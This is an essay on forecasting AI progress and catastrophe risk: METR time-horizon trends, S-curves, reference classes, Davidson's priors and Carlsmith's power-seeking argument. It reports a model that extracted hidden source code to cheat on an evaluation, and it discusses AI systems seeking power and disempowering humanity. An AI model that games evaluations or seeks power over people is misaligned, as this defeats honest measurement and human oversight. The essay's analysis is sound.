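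Some evidence suggests that the rate has recently changed. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as before. METR's researchers estimate that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Others would find this hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

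In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Under this rival explanation, if spending is the cause, the acceleration should fade once companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly, whereas if AI is speeding up AI research, better models may speed it up further.

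### What the score leaves out

When METR added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. When a model succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, the 50% point lies somewhere beyond the end of the data, and the estimate of where depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

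The choice of tasks can change the measured trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time of models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the old models had not changed. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

Cheating by newer models also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such an attempt as a success means the horizon partly measures skill at finding loopholes, while counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly.

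METR has since added much longer tasks, and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

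The longer tasks help with the measurement, but task length may still be the wrong thing to measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. It measures task length by timing people who, like new hires, don't know the project, and an employee who did might finish much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

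Naam thinks this gap makes the famous charts badly misleading. Using figures the companies have published about their own work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. (He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.) The lengths people infer from benchmarks at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times greater.

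OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more encouraging. The estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By those figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research would be around two hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

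How much Naam's gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days each, real work would lag the benchmark by about 22 months. That would move the date for a month's work from 2027 to 2029, still within this decade. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark's growth rate doesn't apply to real work at all. Four months is a short period on which to base this conclusion, just as two years is a short period on which to base a doubling time of 89 days.

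### Exponentials and S-curves

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. A common alternative is the S-curve, also called a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential, slows down and levels off at a ceiling. If E is the value that the exponential would have reached and K is the ceiling, the logistic curve has the value

N = E / (1 + E/K).

Therefore, N/E = 1 − N/K. When the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below.

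Differences that small are easy to miss. Suppose AI progress were already halfway to a permanent ceiling, so that a model had a horizon of 160 minutes instead of the 320 minutes an exponential trend would predict. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 goes down to 170 minutes, so even this large shortfall would be only just outside the margin of error for a single model. Results from several models would reveal the slowdown sooner, but it would already be well under way by then.

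METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It adds that a curve fitted to the early part alone would be almost useless for estimating the ceiling, since tiny changes in the data could change the estimate enormously. Both points seem right. The lack of a visible slowdown is a reason to think the ceiling isn't close, but it is hardly any help in judging whether the ceiling is five doublings away or fifty.

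The long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis is about this problem. Kurzweil thinks a series of ever steeper S-curves adds up to exponential growth. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the Big Bang. Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, replies that anything subject to competition runs into natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one big S-curve for an exponential. The early part of the record can't settle the dispute, because an S-curve and an exponential are nearly the same at that stage.

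Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to find a ceiling. Fisher and Severini recount that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to stabilize at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, and he was right that adoption would have to slow down, since a share of the population cannot pass 100%. Yet he missed by about twenty points even with that known limit, whereas nobody knows the maximum length of task an AI can do, or whether there is one.

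Kurzweil's side has the opposite weakness. A cascade continues only if a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits, and the old technology's record is no evidence that one will. The historian Henry Adams had an early version of the idea in 1904, when he noticed that coal extraction had been doubling at a regular rate and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

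Adams predicted something close to infinite progress for 2025. That year fell in the middle of an AI boom, which might count in his favor, but Fisher and Severini report that productivity growth has slowed across most industrialized countries over the past several decades. Adams had a measured series for coal but none for thought. He extended the coal trend to thought by analogy, and the regularity of the coal figures did not support that analogy.

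### Growth that speeds up

The longest trend used in this debate is the growth of the world economy over thousands of years. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to it. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* reports that Roodman's model, projected forward, implies explosive growth by some time between 2043 and 2065. Explosive growth here means the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, which would double it about every two years and eight months.

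The model produces this result because its growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. In an exponential, every doubling takes the same time. If instead the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, then the economy doubles infinitely many times within 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 years. If output Y grows at the rate dY/dt = aY^(1+b), then b = 0 gives an exponential, and any b above zero gives a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

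A feedback loop could plausibly explain such a curve. A richer world can feed more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas make the world richer. The loop weakened in modern times, when prosperous families began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, because a richer world could buy more computers, and AI running on them could produce new ideas.

No economy will become infinite, so the model must fail before the date for which it predicts infinite output. At most, it indicates that growth could speed up dramatically before then. Even the evidence for this is weaker than several thousand years of data would suggest. Nobody measured world output in the ancient world, so the early figures are modern reconstructions. The projected acceleration would also have to resume after a long interruption. Karnofsky notes that Roodman's report had no external review, although much of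 its analysis went into a later report that did. The later report concluded more modestly that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century, which seems to be about as much as the long record can support.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, seems to point the other way. It measures how much progress each unit of research effort yields, and finds that this productivity may be halving about every thirteen years. Computer chips, farming and cancer research all show declines. If the halving continues, a country would have to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep improving at the same rate, and after 39 years it would need eight times as much.

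This is compatible with the steady trends that Farmer and Lafond studied. Chips can keep improving at a constant rate while each researcher contributes less, as long as companies keep hiring more researchers. But a steady trend may then depend on inputs that cannot grow at the same pace forever. A forecaster who looked only at the improvement would miss this and have no warning that the trend would slow when the hiring stopped.

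Bloom's finding doesn't refute Roodman's projection either. Growth can accelerate if research effort increases faster than ideas get harder to find, and AI might increase that effort a great deal. An AI company that doubled its effective research staff every year would far more than offset a halving of research productivity every thirteen years. But the thirteen-year figure is an average across many fields, and ideas in AI could be getting harder to find much faster than that. Bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips or the time it takes to run an experiment could also limit what the extra effort achieves. The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI bear on this question more directly than the growth of the economy since antiquity does, though they cover only months.

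### From a trend to a conclusion

Suppose somebody argues that because METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, AI will transform the economy soon after September 2027. They need a reason to expect the doublings to continue, and the steadiness of the trend so far is only a weak one. A better reason would be an explanation of what has driven the progress and why it will last another two years. Some models that forecast when transformative AI will arrive use the same data more carefully.

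Some trends come with an account of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, singles out trends in computing power because they follow from the economics of hardware. It adds that capital investment reflects informed bets by people with money at stake. The researchers are much less confident in benchmarks, because leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them.

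Even if the doublings continue, he has to show that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. The figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that so far it carries over only partly. He also needs an argument that AI able to do a month's programming would transform the whole economy, not just the software industry. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a month's programming might manage only minutes of another job the economy depends on.

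People who expect the trend to fail also have to defend their prediction. Every exponential trend ends, but someone who says this one will end before AI can do a month's work (167 hours) has to explain why the limit is that low. Someone who accepts the trend but denies that it matters should be able to say which kinds of work will remain out of AI's reach, and why the methods that have worked for programming won't work there.

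## Judging by past cases

A forecaster with no trend to extend can still ask how often similar things have happened. They pick a reference class, start from its base rate, and adjust for how the new case differs.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called judging by past cases the outside view. The inside view is a prediction based on the details of the particular case. In the 1970s Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members, including an experienced colleague, guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked that colleague how similar teams had done, and he replied that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years to finish the curriculum.

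Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate, provided people apply both equally well. Freitas-Groff quotes them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to support applying the outside view to AI. He adds that the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

The economist Robin Hanson has applied the outside view to history as a whole. Economic growth sped up enormously when people took up farming, and again when they industrialized. Hanson argues that if a third jump resembled those two, the world economy would double in weeks instead of years. But two cases are too few to show how much such jumps vary.

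### One case, many classes

Suppose an actuary wants to know how likely a 58-year-old man is to die within ten years. The man smokes, runs marathons and has two parents in their nineties. Smokers his age die at one rate and marathon runners at another, so the estimate depends on which class the actuary uses, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. A wide class provides plenty of data, but much of it is about people unlike this man. Hardly anyone shares all three traits, so a class narrow enough to match him provides almost no data.

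Judging by past cases works worse for human extinction. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* looks at events that killed a large share of humanity and at extinctions of species. It counts 11 events that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. None of them came close to killing everyone, and the species that died out had no farms, vaccines or governments to help them survive.

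Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. Even people who don't share this view complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Yudkowsky objects that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation, and Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should start one. Freitas-Groff also thinks that some classes are plainly better than others, and that it helps to see which class a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. That seems right, but it makes the method more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

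### Davidson's model

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses past cases to estimate when somebody will build AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what this person should expect.

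Davidson starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had already seen one day with a sunrise and one without before the first day. By the same rule, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the next year is 1/66. Applying the rule to each year from 2020 gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

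Davidson thinks this is too high, because Laplace's rule starts from even odds. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, yet ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a smaller number, f, the chance of success on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts that all have the same chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, so each failure lowers the estimate of it. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

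1/(1/f + n).

Davidson's preferred value of f is 1/300. It is as if the forecaster had already watched 300 attempts and seen one succeed, and every real failure adds one more attempt to the total. With 70 failed yearly trials since 1956, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 70) = 1/370. The chance of failing in each of the next ten years is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 ≈ 0.974,

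because all the other numbers cancel. That leaves about a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years.

In this model, seventy years of failure to build AGI only reduce the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370, though people sometimes argue from these failures that there is no reason to expect AGI soon. Someone who started at 1/300 gave AGI only about a 19% chance of arriving by now, so its absence should not surprise them much. A very low forecast has to come mainly from a very low starting chance, f, which means believing even before anyone had tried that the problem was likely to take many centuries.

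### Where the starting number comes from

Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose f. The ten-year chances below come from putting his values into the formula with 70 failures.

| Reference class | Suggested f | Chance of AGI in ten years | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% | Most |
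| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on stricter assumptions 1/300 | Below 5.6%, or 2.6% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4% | Least |

The best data are about mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers least like AGI. For the class he considers most relevant, he lists 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. But the list leaves out goals that nobody reached, so it makes success look more common than it is. He tries to allow for this in his conservative figure. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

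A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability, and calls the model useless. It is odd to describe research as a yearly lottery draw, and the model even implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one.

Davidson replies that the trials need not be real, because the model can be treated as a spread of credence over how much effort AGI will take. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs, which makes early success very unlikely. Keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, he found that requiring two breakthroughs raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. This is a good answer to the complaint about the lottery. But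 his calculation assumes only that at least one breakthrough is still missing, so someone with good reason to think five are missing should give a lower estimate.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year is a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore counted each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. He set the starting chance so that, for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, this method would give the same answer as counting years. At that rate, the total would roughly double between 2020 and 2036. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which would increase the total to more than five times its 2020 level. The extra trials raised his estimate for 2036 from about 4% to 8%.

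He also counted increases in the computing power used for the largest training run, treating five doublings as equal to one doubling of research. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run at the time, had cost about $4.6 million, and he considered two possible costs for the largest run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. These imply about 11 and 21 doublings of computing power, or roughly two and four doublings of research. The resulting chances are 7% and 13%. His central estimate by this method was higher, at 15%, mostly because he gave half the weight to calculations that start from a recent date and so leave out most of the failures.

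Davidson then combined the three ways of counting and assigned a 10% initial chance to AGI being impossible. Karnofsky lists the central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Davidson thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

Since Davidson gave those figures in 2021, the chance of AGI by 2036 in the version that counts years has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, only because ten years remain instead of sixteen. Spending has grown much faster than his lower assumption, which allowed for $100 million by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. His figure may cover more than computing, but many of the trials that Davidson expected by 2036 have probably already happened and failed. Companies can still complete many more by then.

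The model does not factor in what AI can do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, since AI was then far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low. The version that counts years would still give 2.6% if AI had not improved at all since 2021. Davidson has since turned to evidence that the model excludes. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists a 2026 article of his arguing that a shortage of data would slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

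### Mammoths, asteroids and inventions

In 2023, Freitas-Groff collected rates from many reference classes to find priors for what superhuman AI would do once it existed. These priors are credences to hold before considering the specific arguments about AI. For human extinction caused by AI by 2070, they range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

He does not say exactly which class produces each end of the range, but his tables make it fairly clear. The lowest figures come from other threats to human survival for which scientists have some data, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons. Over fifty years, the highest of these risks is about 1 in 1,800, and their weighted average is about 1 in 19,000. Someone who treats AI as one more claimed threat to human survival will therefore start with a very low probability.

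The highest figures come from what people did to other animals. After humans arrived, about 67% of the genera (groups of related species) of very large animals died out. If AI affects us as we affected those animals, that suggests a 67% chance of human extinction. But other apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of none that has wiped out a species. He therefore divides by the four genera of great apes and gets about 17%, or 1 in 6. Dividing instead by all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%. All three figures use the same extinctions and differ only in which primates count as earlier cases of superior intelligence.

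The rate of these extinctions varied by region, and that variation is more useful than the overall rate. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the large animals died out. In Africa and Eurasia, 11% to 26% did. If humans caused these losses, the speed of their arrival may have mattered as much as their intelligence, which would be a reason to worry more about AI that improves suddenly. A forecaster who notices what raises or lowers the rate within a class of cases has some basis for adjusting it.

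Freitas-Groff also considered past inventions that people might have expected to kill everyone. None did, but his formula, like Laplace's, starts from even odds, and it gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) after n harmless inventions. After nine, the probability of extinction is still 5%. He accepts that this is probably too high, though nobody would have survived to record an invention that did kill everyone.

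His other question was what share of the resources now available to humans AI would control, and his priors range from 5% to 60%. The low end is close to the average for newly intelligent species, which is about 6% when he spreads humanity's gains across other apes and primates. The high end comes from projecting the automation of work forward fifty years, which gives between 34% and 69%. But automating work is different from taking control. A washing machine, for example, does nearly all of a family's laundry without controlling any of the family's resources. The high end is an estimate of how much work AI might do, and concluding that people would lose control of it requires a further argument.

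Freitas-Groff concludes that a single-digit or low double-digit percent chance of extinction is consistent with past cases, while anything much higher requires a very particular choice of reference class. In comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* at the Effective Altruism Forum, he says his own final probabilities are all higher than these priors, so he adjusted upward for considerations that the past cases do not capture. Someone who doubts those considerations has no reason to make the same adjustment.

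### Who bears the burden of proof?

Many people think that anyone who predicts a break with history must supply special evidence. Ted Sanders, a forecaster who doubts that transformative AI is near, offers a version of this view as a hypothesis. He points out that nobody has built AGI, no technology has killed everyone, and no highly deadly technology has been cheap and easy to copy. Skeptics can therefore cite the historical record, while people who fear extinction have to explain why the future will be different.

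The size of that burden depends on the reference class. Evidence raises a person's odds in proportion to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Someone who starts at 1 in 6 needs evidence that is only five times as likely. People who choose different reference classes can therefore agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and still disagree about whether this claim is extraordinary.

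In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky addresses the suspicion that such forecasts are too wild. He gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. A skeptic could reply that humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important.

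Karnofsky answers that this century was not chosen at random. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at its present rate for more than about another eighty centuries, so the present period must be exceptional. AI research is also less than a century old, so the next few decades will contain a large share of all the effort put into it by then. Even without these points, he thinks a prior of about 1 in 1,000 is defensible, assuming that humanity will probably spread through the galaxy within the next thousand centuries. He admits that this is still roughly a hundred times too low for his claim.

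Karnofsky appeals to Davidson's model to reduce the remaining burden. His own credences in transformative AI are more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and he describes Davidson's figures as lower "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but moving from Davidson's 13% for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence that is nearly seven times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Good evidence about AI could be that strong, but Karnofsky's 2060 forecast would then depend mostly on that evidence rather than on Davidson's model.

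His reply also supports some forecasts more than others. The unprecedented economic growth of the past two centuries is a reason to expect more large changes, perhaps including transformative AI. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, because the world's population also grew about eightfold in that time.

Some skeptics would wait until a mature field of experts agrees on the forecast. Karnofsky accepts that the discussion is small and insular, but says that no such field exists and that transformative AI might arrive before one forms. He adds that if everybody ignored ideas without expert backing, no new idea could gain that backing. This is a good reason to examine the forecast now, but it does not make the forecast more likely to be true.

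Sanders thinks the burden may explain why people who fear AI rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. They may do so because they have no historical case to point to, rather than because they especially like such arguments.

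## Arguing step by step to a conclusion about AI

Suppose a government plans to dam a valley that has never flooded. The village church stands 140 metres above sea level, and the reservoir will fill to 160 metres. The villagers can compare the two heights and be sure that the church will end up under water, even though there is no trend towards flooding and the base rate of floods in the valley is zero.

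People who expect an AI catastrophe reason in a similar way, but their premises are much harder to check than the height of a church. Anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion, however unprecedented, but it is reasonable to doubt the conclusion if you doubt even one premise.

### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) contains the best-known short argument of this kind. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

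The conclusion depends on several premises that Good left unstated. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the process has to repeat, so that the second machine builds a third and the third a fourth. Each improvement must also be large enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. The machines must be able to get the chips, electricity and experimental results they need, and each round must be fairly short, or the explosion would take centuries.

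In the passage that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect machines to surpass us, but doubt they would be docile, so they reach the opposite practical conclusion.

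I. J. Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century (SuperintelligenceRecord, *I. J. Good*). He was wrong, but we can learn little from his mistake about what would happen once somebody did build one.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks the argument's unstated premises, giving five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. Some advocates expect machines to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas also get harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in America in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of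 a job becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Chips face physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His fifth reason is that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

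The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply one of the missing premises by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing cannot show what happens after researchers have made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Chalmers's example seems far too weak to support a premise that must hold through many rounds of improvement.

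However, Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The doubling also lets the same computers do twice as much research per day, so the next one takes 1.4/2 = 0.7 times as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead takes 2.8 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. Ord derives the general rule from a standard economic model of research. With the number of computers fixed, efficiency A grows at the rate

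dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β),

where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Ord also warns that this is a model of cheaper AI labor, and that greater intelligence might behave differently.

Nobody knows the value of λ for AI researchers. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper Davidson co-wrote in reply to skeptical philosophers, led to an argument about λ. A commenter objected that running two identical AI systems is not like hiring two different researchers, who each bring their own ideas and training. Davidson's co-author answered that ordinary hiring has diminishing returns too, because each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last. The commenter replied that in a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer, every copy would share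 all her blind spots, so adding copies would help less and less.

Ord's own objection is that each round takes time. If training a new model always takes at least three months, there can be at most four rounds a year, and capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. This counts against models like Nick Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But four large improvements a year could still be more than any government could keep up with. Davidson and his co-author similarly argue that a weaker version of Good's claim is easier to defend than the extreme one and nearly as worrying. The weaker version seems credible, but Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

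### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer argument for the claim that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, stating each premise and assigning it a credence. He emphasizes rapid self-improvement by machines less than Good does. His argument is about systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed, and outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as science or military strategy. Power is useful for almost any objective, so such a system may have a reason to seek it if its objectives are wrong.

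Each credence in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last two columns show what happens if every credence is a fifth higher, capped at 100%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | Running product | A fifth higher | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 78% | 78% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 96% | 75% |
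| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 48% | 36% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 78% | 28% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 48% | 13.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 13.5% |

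Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Raising each credence by a fifth brings it to about 13%, and lowering each by a fifth brings it to 1.3%. So two people could disagree mildly with Carlsmith at each step, in opposite directions, and reach answers that differ by a factor of ten. When he tried his own low and high figures, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

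The individual credences are more useful than the total. Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives about 8%, Carlsmith's implied chance of catastrophe by 2070 if it becomes possible to build these systems by then. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain in that case, so most of their disagreement with Carlsmith must be about the later premises, whatever they think about dates.

Carlsmith gives his lowest credences to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, because developers select systems for their behavior without directly controlling their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the conditions it meets, and he thinks strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which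 is far less severe than the disempowerment of all humanity.

### Too many steps, or too few

People tend to find a detailed story convincing because each part makes the next seem natural. They commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they judge a whole story more likely than one of its parts. If each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. Cowen distrusts the case for AI catastrophe partly because it has so many parts. Multiplying the credences, as Carlsmith does, makes a person notice how quickly the uncertainty grows.

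Multiplying probabilities can also make a likely event look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination. According to Yudkowsky, people make this error when they list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply these to get a tiny one.

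Splitting an event into many stages and giving each too low a probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Getting to work tomorrow requires waking up, finding your keys, starting the car and so on. If you split the morning into twenty stages and give each a 90% chance, you will conclude that you have only a 12% chance of arriving. The multiplication is correct, but most of those stages are more than 99% likely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake, because they have learned to distrust such high numbers.

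A second mistake is to forget that each stage changes what one should expect of the next. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's advice to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened before judging a later one. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anyone tries them, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is

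0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

or nearly three times as high. Once the first safeguard fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance of failing too.

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method has this kind of problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He assigned each credence on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, and he was willing to go as high as 95%. He also tried a version with only three premises, which gives 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%, but this is a weak check because he was deliberately keeping his answers consistent.

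The objection seems most persuasive against his fifth premise. By that stage, developers have ignored or mishandled the warnings, and AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Carlsmith agrees that things would be "looking dire", yet he gives only a 40% chance that humanity then loses control. Raising that to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

A third mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as one in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

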